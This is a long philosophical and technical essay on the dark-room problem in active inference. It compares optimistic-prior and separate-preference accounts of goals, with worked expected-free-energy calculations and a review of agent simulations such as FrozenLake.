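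Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by replacing the dark room with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent whose optimism covers only its bodily needs should be happy to stay there for ever, but most people would want to leave.

A defender can add optimistic predictions about meeting friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone then ask what makes these predictions optimistic. Optimism is roughly predicting that what you want to happen will happen, so it already presupposes desires. An ascetic might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation and dread a feast with friends. A defender cannot use evolution to determine which predictions are optimistic either, because ascetics often act against the drives that evolution gave them.

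A defender could avoid the circular definition by giving up the word "optimistic" and listing the predictions that each person holds with high precision. The ascetic's list would include solitude, and somebody else's would include the feast. But the lists would differ from person to person just as desires do, and a psychologist would have to work out what was on them from the same evidence.

### Leaving now to predict better later

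*Curious Inferences*, the other 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that an agent may accept more error now to have less later. By exploring, the agent learns how the world works and can then bring its observations closer to its expectations. The formal version of this argument relies on the information term in expected free energy. Lundh repeats an example from a 2018 interview with Friston: most people in a dark room would first turn on the light, because this resolves their uncertainty about what is there.

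This answer explains more than the others, since nobody has to specify in advance that light is good. Once the light is on and the room turns out to be empty, the agent has nothing more to learn there, so it can move on to the next room and then the street. But this leaves open what the agent does once it has learned most of what it can.

Whether the agent leaves the room also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that staying produces 0.1 units of surprise an hour. Leaving produces 2 units an hour for the first ten hours, while the agent is learning, and 0.05 an hour after that. The two totals are equal after 390 hours, or about 16 days, so an agent that looks ahead a week will stay and one that looks ahead a month will leave. Sun and Firestone ask whether the right period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Seth and colleagues speak only of "long temporal horizons",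 which could fit almost any behaviour.

Some pleasures do not seem to improve prediction over any period. People replay favourite songs and reread poems they know by heart. A terminally ill patient may take the trip she has always wanted, though she will have little time to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail, but they call such behaviour rare. They regard the free energy principle as a framework that produces testable hypotheses, for instance about eye movements, rather than as a hypothesis to test. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which phenomena the framework explains, and that art, adventure and charity are the ones in dispute. Success with eye movements supports the models of eye movements, but it hardly supports the larger claim that reducing prediction error explains everything people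 do.

In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished archived letter, Klein (2020) adds that survival problems are urgent and that "in the long run" is no help when a lion is approaching. This is a little unfair, since an agent that plans for the long run has every reason to run from lions. Klein's concern about speed is more serious. If the higher levels of the brain receive only error signals, identifying an object may take many guesses.

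Schwartenbeck and colleagues give a different argument for exploration. Under their formula, an agent that finds several outcomes almost equally desirable tends to visit all of them, which may be why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. But the formula starts from a prior over desired outcomes, and they admit it does not fully explain appreciation of the fine arts.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent whose preference distribution favours transitions that its model predicts with confidence. Under the conventional rule for choosing actions, this preference recreates the dark-room problem. The researchers change a scaling parameter so that the agent improves its model instead. This is good engineering, but it makes the agent's curiosity depend on a setting that the researchers chose.

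### A belief in one's own existence

Not all defenders accept the appeal to optimism. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, point out that an agent that expects to sit in the dark and goes to find a dark room is also fulfilling its expectations, though there is nothing optimistic about doing so. They argue that all thinking in active inference is "wishful", but in a neutral sense, because an agent can wish for doom and gloom and act to bring them about.

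They use "optimism" only for a bias that psychologists have measured, in which people and many other animals overestimate the chance of good outcomes and learn more from good news than from bad. This bias can help by encouraging an agent to engage with the world, and they cite their own work with rats given psilocybin as support. But it can also do harm. In one study, optimists had better immune responses than pessimists to brief stress but worse responses to stress that lasted more than a week.

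Fisher and Hohwy's own account of why an agent leaves the dark room starts from the fact that nothing stays the same forever. The agent believes that its surroundings will become more volatile, so it gradually loses confidence in its predictions about the room. It moves on in the hope of being safe somewhere else for a while. This behavior rests on a belief at the highest level of the agent's model, "I exist", which they equate with the belief that the world still offers chances to reduce uncertainty.

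This explains why an agent might be restless even in a comfortable place. But if the room stays the same, an agent that learns how quickly things change should trust it more over time. The world outside is volatile too, so the agent also needs to believe that leaving will help. And a belief in one's own existence does not obviously explain why someone would go on hunger strike, or why a dying patient would want to see the sea.

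### Where the goal comes from

Both sides have recently repeated their positions. In a 2024 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that if the point of perception and action were to reduce surprise, animals would stay in the dark as much as possible. Lundh answered in March 2026 that this objection does not apply to the theory, because surprise is always relative to a model and human models include a preference for light over darkness. The reply is correct, but it explains the behaviour by a preference, which is roughly what Godfrey-Smith thought the theory was missing. Lundh also says that values should not be reduced to beliefs, because prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions.

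Nearly all the answers add a goal that does not follow from the aim of reducing prediction error. This goal may be a fixed prior about food and light, a prediction that the agent will leave the room, an optimistic prediction or the belief "I exist". Curiosity is the partial exception, because an agent that plans ahead has a reason to gather information whatever else it prefers. Even then, someone has to decide how far ahead the agent looks and what it will do with the information.

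Friston would say that inherited goals do not come from outside, because evolution also reduces free energy. Van de Cruys and colleagues make the more modest claim that once theorists have specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from reducing error in the long run. That could be a testable theory, provided theorists fix the expectations before they observe the behaviour. But a cave beetle and a squirrel would both be reducing error, and the theory would predict different lives for them only because of their initial expectations.

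Some researchers accept this and change what they require of the model. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and attributed it to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a model exists to guide action, it can contain useful inaccuracies, including expectations that work as goals. Sims considers adding a separate process that seeks rewards instead of reducing surprise. This solves the problem immediately but gives up on explaining perception and action by a single principle.

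Taking the agent's goals as given is acceptable in itself, since decision theory also starts from preferences without explaining where they come from. It is a problem only for those who claim to have replaced desires with predictions, because the goals that get the agent out of the dark room still function as desires.

### Predicting the worst

Another difficulty remains whatever goals are chosen, as long as those goals are just more predictions. People often predict things they hope will not happen. In Sun and Firestone's example, someone going out for the evening knows from experience that she will probably drink too much, so she asks her friends to keep an eye on her and takes less cash. On the usual explanation, she believes she will drink too much and desires not to.

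If predictions fulfil themselves, she should do the opposite, because the mechanism that is supposed to make her eat when she predicts eating should also make her drink when she predicts drinking. Each sober hour would be a prediction error that another drink would remove. Her warning would make things worse, because her friends now also expect her to get drunk and should buy her drinks to reduce their own prediction errors. Sun and Firestone accept that some people sabotage themselves in this way. But people who expect the stock market to crash do not usually try to crash it, and those who expect their candidate to lose do not campaign for the opponent.

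Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that the woman may be wrong about what she predicts, and really expects to stay sober. But that would make her implausibly ignorant of her own mind, given how carefully she is preparing for the opposite. The second is that she may really predict that she will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it. Either outcome would fulfil this prediction, so it cannot explain why she takes the steps. Nor does it explain the stock market case, where most people who fear a crash do nothing either way.

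A better reply from defenders is that the predictions that set off movement are about the body. The woman's forecast that she will get drunk tonight is not about her muscles, so it need not make her lift the glass. She moves because she predicts that her hand will put some of the cash back in the drawer. This explains why a forecast need not bring about what it predicts, but not why she makes that prediction about her hand. An expectation of being fed is supposed to lead to movements that bring food closer, while her expectation of getting drunk leads to movements that make it less likely. Her confidence cannot explain this difference, since she might be surer of getting drunk tonight than of getting dinner.

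The difficulty goes away if she has separate numbers for how likely she thinks an outcome is and how much she prefers it. Suppose she gives a sober evening a probability of 0.1 if she goes out with a full wallet, and 0.6 if she takes £20 and tells a friend. Her preference distribution gives a sober evening 0.9. She chooses the second plan because 0.6 is closer to 0.9. She can do this without believing that she is likely to stay sober with a full wallet.

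## Goals as a separate distribution of preferred outcomes

Newer active inference models give an agent two separate numbers, one for what it expects and one for what it prefers, as the example of the woman with £20 required. Junker and colleagues argue that such models amount to a different theory from the one with optimistic priors. They call the older theory "optimistic" predictive processing and the newer one "preference" predictive processing, and complain that both supporters and critics have treated the two as one. Their argument depends on how the newer models choose an action.

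### The A, B and C matrices

In a simple example, an agent is in a building where every room is either all red or all blue. The hidden state is the kind of room it is in, and the observation is the colour it sees. Each observation depends only on the current state, and each state depends only on the previous state and the agent's action. Engineers call this setup a partially observable Markov decision process.

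The agent's model consists of matrices, or tables of probabilities. Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here a red room always looks red and a blue room always looks blue. Matrix B gives the probability of ending up in each state after each action. Staying keeps the agent in the same room, and going through the door takes it to a red room with probability 0.6. Matrix C holds the preferred outcomes, as logarithms of the probabilities in the preference distribution P(o|C). This agent's distribution gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) also lists a matrix D, which holds the agent's expectations about where it starts.

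Suppose the agent has not looked at the walls yet, and D gives a probability of 0.95 to a blue room. The agent uses B to predict where each policy would take it and A to predict what it would see there. It predicts that it will see red with a probability of 0.05 if it stays and 0.6 if it moves. These forecasts do not depend on C, so the agent would make the same ones if it hated red.

### Scoring a policy

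The agent then gives each policy a score, its expected free energy, G. Lower scores are better:

G(policy) = KL[Q(o|policy) ‖ P(o|C)] + expected ambiguity

Q(o|policy) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy. The KL divergence, usually called risk, measures how far this forecast is from the preference distribution. Expected ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the hidden state. It is zero here because the kind of room settles the colour, so G is just the risk:

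staying: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.1) = 1.99

moving: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31

A function called a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of −G for each policy and divides by the total:

P(policy) = e^(−G) / (sum of e^(−G) over all policies)

For moving, this is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.14), so the agent moves with probability 0.84. In the version Sajid and colleagues describe, the agent first multiplies G by a precision, which represents its confidence in its ranking of policies. A precision of 3 would raise the probability of moving to 0.99.

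Ambiguity matters when a state does not determine what the agent will see. Suppose a second door leads to a room with a lamp that flickers at random and is red 60% of the time. The agent again predicts red with probability 0.6, so the risk is again 0.31. But even if the agent knew which room it was in, it would not know the colour. This adds an ambiguity of 0.67 and brings G to 0.98, so the agent favours the first door.

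Sajid and colleagues also write the score in a second form, which makes the reason clearer:

G(policy) = −(expected information gain) − (average of ln P(o|C))

Information gain is how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Behind the first door, the agent would learn from the colour which kind of room it had entered, a gain of 0.67, while behind the second it would learn nothing from the colour. Both doors have the same average log preference.

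### Matching and maximising

The agent now faces two other doors, one that leads to a red room for certain and one that does so with a probability of 0.9. The certain door has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, while the other has a risk of zero because the forecast for it equals the preference distribution. The agent slightly favours the less certain door, by 0.53 to 0.47. An agent rewarded for every sight of red would take the certain door.

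According to Sajid and colleagues, maximising reward means trying to spend all one's time in the most rewarding state, whereas matching a distribution means visiting states so that each outcome occurs in proportion to its preferred probability. Matching is an odd account of wanting, because someone who much prefers tea to coffee does not usually want every tenth cup to be coffee.

The difference is narrower than their description suggests, because it depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the 0.9 probability came from a flickering lamp in a known room, the ambiguity would add 0.33 to the uncertain door's score, and the certain door would win with the lower score, 0.11 against 0.33. In the second form of the score, the average log preference always favours certain red, here by 0.22. The agent chooses the uncertain door only because looking at the walls would give it information worth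 0.33. It therefore behaves like a maximiser that also values information, and this looks like matching when every observation reveals the state.

Modellers can also make the agent more single-minded by moving the probability of the preferred outcome closer to 1. With a probability of 0.999 on red, the certain door scores 0.001 and the other scores 0.37. But extreme preferences cause a different problem when an agent still has to learn where its actions lead.

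### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Torresan and colleagues tested this in a three-by-three grid of tiles. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could always tell which tile it was on, so the researchers defined its preferences over hidden states instead of observations. It still had to learn B. A hard goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one tile, while a soft goal spread it over several, with more on those nearer the target. Some agents also had "shaped" goals, which marked out a route by using a separate preference distribution for each time step.

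The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes of five steps. Each agent chose among up to 256 policies, only six of which led to the target. All ten agents with hard, shaped goals reached it in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped goals took longer to learn, and some still missed the target in several later episodes. Without shaping, both kinds of agent improved at first, then did much worse around episode 50. They recovered quickly, and at least 60% of them succeeded in most of the remaining episodes. Agents with soft, unshaped goals reached the target slightly more often than those with hard, unshaped goals, 15% of the time against 14.2%. These are presumably shares of all time steps, which would make the maximum 20%, since an agent taking the shortest route is at the target only for the last of the five steps. With ten agents of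 each kind, such a small difference may be noise.

The agents without shaping came to rate some failing policies above successful ones. They had rarely tried the failing policies and could not predict their outcomes. Torresan and colleagues explain that a vague forecast has a lower KL divergence from a sharply peaked preference than a confident forecast of the wrong tile does.

This can favour a bad policy. Suppose the preference distribution gives the target tile 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. A step that certainly ends on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.6, and one that certainly ends on the target has a risk of 0.08. If the agent has no idea where a step leads and gives each tile a probability of one ninth, the risk is 1.9. A familiar route that takes three steps on wrong tiles and then one on the target has a total risk of 13.9. Four steps with unknown outcomes total only 7.6, so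 the agent rates the unknown policy higher. Shaping removes the problem by making each step of the marked route a preferred one, which reduces the familiar route's total to about 0.3.

A maximiser with the same log preferences would not make this mistake. It would count 13.9 against the familiar route and 16.4 against the unknown one, because a vague forecast would not improve a route's score. So in this setting, ignorance about a policy can make its outcome look more like what the agent wants.

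Two things kept the agents from failing altogether. The variational free energy of each policy, another part of the calculation, penalised unfamiliar policies, though not always enough. The agents also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that included it at that step. All six successful policies consisted of two moves down and two to the right, so the agents usually chose those moves even when no successful policy ranked first.

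Exploration also had an advantage, as agents without shaping eventually found all six routes, while those with hard, shaped goals kept to one and learned less about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the first group might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this. They also conclude that choosing a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, and that minimising free energy does not produce goals without that choice.

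### Preferring red in a blue world

If the agent with the red and blue rooms explores for a long time and finds only blue, it learns to predict blue wherever it goes, but C still gives red a probability of 0.9. Junker and colleagues use a case like this to argue that C is a desire, even though it isn't called one. The agent compares policies against C, and C does not change when the agent's beliefs about its environment change. The older encoding has only one probability for red, so it cannot represent an agent that prefers red but expects blue.

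Their broad sense of "desire" includes a chess player's judgement that one position is better than another. The player chooses a move because she expects its consequences to be close to those she wants, such as her opponent's position crumbling. She does not need to predict first that it is already crumbling.

Junker and colleagues also discuss a woman on a diet who is looking at a cake. If she has only optimistic priors, she has to stubbornly predict that she will not eat it. With separate preferences, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy some of them and still follow the diet, because she gives that policy a high precision. This describes temptation more believably, but like the older theory, it still needs to explain why she gives the diet more precision than the cake, and saying that she is determined to keep to the diet does not explain this.

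Friston and his co-authors described the same models very differently. In the 2015 paper that introduced expected free energy, as Junker and colleagues quote it, preferred outcomes "are simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". Parr, Pezzulo and Friston go further in their 2022 textbook, treating a preference for a course of action as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. "This replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief", they write, though they admit that this will seem strange to people used to keeping value and belief separate.

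They are right about part of the model. The agent's probability of 0.84 for moving is a belief about what it will do, and an accurate one if it picks its action at random with those odds. But this belief, together with A and B, also implies a forecast for red:

0.84 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.51

C assigns red a probability of 0.9. If 0.9 and 0.51 are both beliefs about what the agent will see, the agent contradicts itself. If only 0.51 is such a belief, 0.9 must be something else.

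A defender could say that C describes what this kind of creature expects to observe, an interpretation that Junker and colleagues consider and reject. It avoids the contradiction. Someone can meet a three-legged dog and still believe that dogs have four legs, and an agent stuck among blue rooms could likewise still believe that creatures like it mostly see red. But beliefs about what is typical do not usually make people act. A woman can believe that most people her age have a mortgage without wanting one. The numbers in C guide the agent because the formula for G compares every forecast with them, and any other numbers in the same place would guide it just as well. Junker and colleagues seem right that this role matters more than what the numbers are called.

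Their argument sets a low bar for desire. A thermostat's setting is also a standard that stays the same when the thermometer reading changes, and few people think a thermostat wants anything. This is not a serious problem for a claim about how to explain action, but it would be for a claim about experience or moral status.

Curiosity is harder to fit into their account. On the Humean theory as they define it, only desires can motivate. Yet they say that, without preferred outcomes, the agent picks whichever policy reduces its uncertainty most. Sajid and colleagues found this in simulations with FrozenLake, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning. After they removed the reward, their active inference agent still explored to improve its model. A simple reinforcement learning agent did not, although one that used Bayesian methods did.

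If C contains all of the agent's desires, something other than a desire moved it. Junker and colleagues could answer that the agent also has a desire for information, which is built into the formula for G rather than stored in C. That seems a reasonable way to save the Humean reading. But it means that C alone does not specify what the agent wants, and that an agent with a completely flat preference distribution still has motives.

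### One symbol for two distributions

Some of the disagreement comes from notation. Sajid and colleagues define surprise using P(o), the probability of an observation under the agent's model, or marginal likelihood. Shortly afterwards they write the agent's prior preferences as log P(o), and only later add the C.

The two readings give very different results for the agent that has learned to expect blue. If its model gives blue a probability of 0.95, the surprise at seeing blue is 0.05. Under its preferences, where blue has a probability of 0.1, the "surprise" is 2.3. The statement that the agent acts to minimise −ln P(o) could therefore describe an agent that is content to stay in blue rooms or one that is trying to leave them.

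Bruineberg and colleagues also use the symbol in a third way. They start with how often an observer would find an animal in each condition. A rabbit spends most of its time eating, sheltering, sleeping and mating, and very little in conditions that would kill it. They then move openly from this description to the norm that keeping to its characteristic states is enough for an animal to stay adapted. Under this norm, a human body temperature of 29 degrees counts as surprising. They also use P(o) for the probability of observations under the animal's own model, and they list ln P(o) in their glossary as the animal's preferences.

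For a healthy rabbit on a good day, the three distributions may be nearly the same. In a hard winter they differ. The observer finds the rabbit hungry most days, and the rabbit may well have learned to expect hunger, but it still looks for food. Friston's answer to the dark-room problem relied on a similar overlap, because the woman's low probability for darkness could reflect either her past experience or what she likes. Jelle Bruineberg, the first author of the 2018 paper, later co-wrote with Junker the paper that separates beliefs from preferences.

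In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues object to the notation in a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston, which equates an agent's preferences with the marginal likelihood of its model. They argue that this cannot be right because a generative model has only one marginal distribution over observations, and the preferences are a different distribution, so they are not part of the model. They recommend the name "forecast distribution" for the one that predicts what will happen under each policy, and "target distribution" for the one that encodes what the agent is trying to reach.

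Better names do not make the two fully independent, though. The literature contains four formulas for expected free energy, including the two given above, and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Champion and colleagues could derive all four from one definition, risk over observations plus ambiguity, but only if the target distribution, which encodes the agent's preferences, used the same probabilities of observations given states as the agent's model (matrix A).

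This limits what the agent can prefer. Suppose the building has two rooms with flickering lamps, one red 80% of the time and the other 20%. Even if the agent's target is to be in the first room for certain, the highest preferred probability it can give red is 0.8. If the agent then learns that the first lamp is red only 70% of the time, the limit falls to 0.7, although nothing has happened to make red less attractive. In the original building, where every room had a definite colour, any preference would be possible.

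Junker and colleagues quote David Lewis's view that "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. The flickering lamps example breaks that rule. One solution is to define preferences over hidden states, as Torresan and colleagues did. The agent can then have a preference of any strength for being in the first room, and its preference for red follows from that, much as wanting a train ticket follows from wanting to travel. But Champion and colleagues found that only two of the four formulas follow from this definition, and the one with information gain is not among them. A modeller who wants all four formulas has to accept that beliefs restrict preferences over what the agent sees. This restriction is much weaker than equating beliefs with preferences, but it makes the separation between them less complete than the three matrices suggest.

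### Where expected free energy comes from

Many proponents have a more general reason for calling preferences beliefs. If the free energy principle is true, all living things minimise free energy, and G appears to be the same quantity applied to the future. Beliefs and free energy would then be enough to explain action. Andy Clark has called this picture of the mind, which has no real goals or rewards, a desert landscape, though he resists it. Junker and colleagues reply that the principle may imply only that living things behave as if they minimised free energy. In that case, the mechanisms behind their behaviour could still include desires.

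The usual argument for G is that an agent that minimises free energy must believe it will choose policies that minimise free energy in the future. If it believed otherwise, it would choose other policies and so would not minimise free energy. Sajid and colleagues repeat this argument but concede that it gives no method for constructing G.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, tried to construct it. They asked which formula for the future would keep two properties of ordinary variational free energy: it should measure how far the agent's posterior is from its generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. Their answer, the "free energy of the future", differs from expected free energy in one term. Both are averages over the states and observations that the agent predicts:

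free energy of the future: average of ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o, s)

expected free energy: average of ln Q(s|policy) − ln P̃(o, s)

P̃ is a generative model that the modeller has biased towards preferred observations. Q(s|o) is what the agent would believe about the state after seeing the observation, and Q(s|policy) is what it believes beforehand. The average difference between their logarithms is the expected information gain. Expected free energy, G, is the free energy of the future minus this information gain. Subtracting it makes the agent curious, but minimising free energy does not require the subtraction. The subtraction also usually turns the upper bound on surprise into a lower bound, so reducing G can move it further from the surprise it was supposed to limit.

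Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent using the free energy of the future would actively avoid exploring. That may be too strong. If P̃ combines the preferred observations with the agent's own posterior, as it does in their account of expected free energy, then ln Q(s|o) cancels out. This leaves only the average surprise under the preferences, which neither rewards nor penalises gaining information. An agent that minimised it would choose the door to certain red, where the average surprise is 0.11, over the other door, where it is 0.33. So the natural extension of free energy into the future seems to give an ordinary maximiser, and both the curiosity and the appearance of matching seem to come from a term that has to be added.

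They propose replacing expected free energy with a score that starts from the explicit aim of bringing what the agent predicts closer to what it desires. This score needs two generative models. The agent learns an accurate one from experience and makes a temporary copy that it biases towards its preferences. They point out that this solves a puzzle about agents that have only a biased model, since such agents would presumably misjudge their present situation as well as their future. Vance, and Yon and colleagues, had raised much the same worry with the example of reaching for a mug. Here, researchers working within active inference separated the two models for a practical reason, because the agent has to perceive accurately in order to plan.

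Sajid and colleagues rejected the proposal in a footnote. They said that the new score leaves out ambiguity, so agents that use it do not seek information, whereas active inference is about curious agents. Millidge and colleagues had said that their score contains exactly the same information gain as G. Both descriptions are algebraically accurate, but the example of the two doors supports Sajid and colleagues. Without the ambiguity term, the informative door and the flickering lamp both score 0.31, so the agent has no reason to prefer information to noise. However, Sajid and colleagues keep the term because it produces the behaviour they want to model. That is a good reason to choose a formula, but it does not show that the formula follows from the free energy principle.

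*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), a thesis, repeats the argument that expected free energy fails the conditions for a free energy of the future. By October 2026 the distinction had become standard, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) introduces variational and expected free energy as separate quantities with different uses. If modellers choose G for the behaviour it produces, we cannot infer from the free energy principle that the numbers in C are beliefs. Nor can we infer it from their probabilistic form, since the agent's forecast for red and its preference for red share that form and can still differ.

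## How preferences are learned and revised

The agent in the blue world learned to expect blue but still preferred red. If its forecasts and preferences are both just probabilities, the difference between them may be how they change. For example, a clearing sky should weaken a belief that it will rain, but it need not weaken a wish for rain.

### Any values with any credences

David Lewis held that any values can go with any credences, or degrees of belief. If so, two people can agree about the chance of rain tomorrow, and about everything else, while one hopes for rain and the other dreads it. In *Desire as belief II*, Lewis (1999) credits Hume with the idea that our actions serve our values according to our credences.

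Lewis also tried to prove that wanting something cannot be the same as believing it good. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.5 to taking a walk tonight and, independently, 0.5 to a walk being good. She then learns that at least one of these is true. This rules out one of four equally likely combinations, so the probability that a walk is good rises to 2/3. If she supposes that she will take the walk, however, the probability that it is good is still 1/2. If wanting were believing good, she would therefore want the walk less when she supposes that she will take it. Lewis assumed that how much she wants it should not depend on that supposition, a condition that decision theorists call Invariance.

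*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that this condition conflicts with the version of decision theory Lewis used, although it also refutes every version of the view with only two levels of goodness, like the one in the example. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had already found another way to avoid the proof, by letting what counts as good depend partly on the agent's own mind. So the proof is less decisive than many people have thought. It also targets a different view, since active inference identifies wanting something with expecting it, not with thinking it good. The point about independence is more useful here because it suggests a test. If a state is a desire, it should be able to change without a change in the agent's beliefs about the world, and vice versa.

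### Contaminated water

Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, used Lewis's point to construct a dilemma. As Junker and colleagues present it, a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction can make her drink only if it resists revision, but she has to revise it at once if she learns that the water is contaminated.

If a preference for drinking is a prediction that one will drink when thirsty, ordinary Bayesian updating revises the preference in the wrong circumstances. Suppose a hiker has drunk on 98 of the last 100 occasions when she was thirsty. If she then gets lost and is thirsty 50 times without drinking, the proportion falls to 98/150, or about 0.65, and the prediction weakens just when she most needs water. A notice that the water is contaminated contains no information about how often she drinks, so it weakens the prediction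 only if she already expects to avoid bad water.

Theorists could add an exception for contaminated water, as they could for a day of fasting, but Junker and colleagues object that the list of exceptions would be practically endless. Some exceptions would even need their own exceptions, because someone dying of thirst may be right to drink slightly dirty water.

An agent with separate beliefs and desires can work out what to do when the need arises, without a rule about contamination. Suppose the woman values quenching her thirst at 10, being ill at −50 and buying a bottle at −2. If she thinks tap water has a 1% chance of making her ill, it is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 to her, and the bottle is worth 10 − 2 = 8. After reading the notice, she puts the chance at 60%. Tap water is now worth 10 − 30 = −20, so she buys the bottle. If there were no bottle and going without water would kill her, she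 would drink from the tap.

Klein and Junker and colleagues describe this as a change in desire, because she now prefers bottled water to tap water. But only a belief has changed in the example, and the new preference follows from it. The case therefore shows that she needs separate values, but not that she has to learn new ones.

Active inference can handle this case in the same way once the agent has a preference distribution. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a common method, in which modellers fix the agent's preferences over observations and the agent counts which states produce them. The agent would still prefer health to illness, but it would learn that the tap now leads to illness. Counting can be slow, and if the agent misjudges which state it is in, it adds counts to the wrong state.

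An agent can change course faster if its model already includes the possibility of a change. In the FrozenLake simulations by Sajid, Ball and colleagues, the agent crossed a three-by-three grid to reach a Frisbee and avoid a hole. Its fixed preferences favoured the Frisbee over the hole by a factor of about 3,000. When the researchers swapped the two locations, the agent's score dropped to zero for one episode and then recovered. Its model already allowed for either arrangement, so it inferred the swap and changed its route without changing its preferences. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent without that knowledge needed many more episodes to recover.

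Klein's dilemma is serious for the older encoding, where the same prediction has to serve as both belief and desire, but much less so for the newer one. The newer encoding still needs an account of how basic preferences change, as when someone comes to like bitter coffee or loses interest in a hobby she once loved. In these cases the preference distribution itself, matrix C, has to change.

### Goals that come and go with precision

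Van de Cruys and colleagues explained how goals change without positing separate preferences, in a box titled "Creating and Dissolving Goals by Precision Tuning". In their account, a prediction becomes a goal when it gains precision and stops being one when it loses it. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it when a person repeats an action until it becomes a habit, adopts the expectations of parents or friends, or reduces prediction errors faster than expected. In a hunger striker, for example, political expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of being fed.

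This fits part of the case well. The striker can stay hungry throughout because she still predicts being fed, and that prediction only has less influence. But Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that precision depends on how confident a person is that she can bring about what she expects. With a tray of food in front of her, the striker can be almost certain of being able to eat, but she may doubt that the government will ever give in. If confidence decided the matter, she would eat. A defender could reply that the competing prediction is only "I will leave the tray", which is just as easy to fulfil. But then she can fulfil either prediction about equally easily, so something else has to explain why she leaves the food.

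The end of the strike is harder to explain. Suppose the government concedes on the fortieth day and she eats that evening. Forty days of refusing food should have made refusal more of a habit, and so made her prediction that she will refuse more precise. Perhaps she predicted all along that she would refuse food until the government conceded. But she might also have stopped because the other strikers voted to, or because she found out that their leader had lied to her. The prediction would need a clause for each of these, as it did for the water.

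A prisoner deciding whether to join a hunger strike might adjust the precision herself to suit the situation. Junker and colleagues object that this puts a second agent inside her, and that agent's choices would also need explaining. Otherwise, the precision has to follow from her evidence, and it is unclear what evidence would lead her to join the strike while her equally well-informed cellmate keeps eating.

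The child who saw herself as a maths whiz might want to be good at maths more than ever after she revises that expectation. But if the goal and the belief are the same expectation, the evidence that corrects the belief should also weaken the goal.

### Preferences learned by counting

Van de Cruys and colleagues also remark that people often infer their values from what they have done, instead of acting on values they already know. Sajid, Ball and colleagues, including Friston, built agents that work this way. In further simulations on the frozen lake, they removed the agent's preferences and let it learn new ones by the same rule it could use to learn about its surroundings. The agent keeps a count for every outcome, starting at 1, and adds to it whenever it observes that outcome. The preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total of all the counts.

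In a simplified version, suppose an episode lasts 15 time steps. The agent crosses two patches of ice, falls into the hole on its third move and cannot get out, so it observes the hole 13 times.

| Outcome | Starting count | Count after one episode | Preferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 1 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Hole | 1 | 14 | 0.78 |
| Frisbee | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

The agent now prefers the hole to the Frisbee by a factor of 14. If it heads for the hole in the next episode and again observes it 13 times, the factor rises to 27. If it had reached the Frisbee first and stayed there, the numbers for the hole and the Frisbee would be swapped. The calculation doesn't include anything good about the Frisbee or bad about the hole.

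In the real simulations, the agents learned separate preferences for each time step, but the outcome was similar. Some came to seek out the hole and others the Frisbee. When an agent learned about the lake and its own preferences together, it explored at first because every location offered something to learn. After five trials it went straight to the hole. According to Sajid, Ball and colleagues, the hole became attractive because the agent encountered it first and then kept observing it. Junker and colleagues describe this as an agent meeting obstacles more often than the goal. The agent did observe the hole more often, but the lake had only one hole and one Frisbee.

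They accept the result. In their words, the agent concludes "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes", and they count it as successful if it keeps behaving consistently. They also suggest that the outcomes an agent can achieve support its survival. The simulations cannot show this because nothing on the lake could kill the agent, whereas a mouse that came to prefer the first trap it fell into would soon die.

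In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) tried the same rule in larger worlds. They first trained a neural network to model each world, then froze it so that only the preferences could change. On a 16-by-16 lake that stayed the same, the agents settled in a small area and grew increasingly confident that they preferred it. When the researchers changed the map every 20 steps, the agents explored much more widely. When the map changed at every step, the agents went back to satisfying fixed preferences and headed straight for one of two locations, whatever the map looked like.

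The researchers also built a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to one would often stay there. The researchers attribute this partly to how quickly the counts for grey built up. This behaviour resembles the dark-room problem, which a separate preference distribution was supposed to solve. These agents had such a distribution, but it did not help because they learned it from whatever they saw most.

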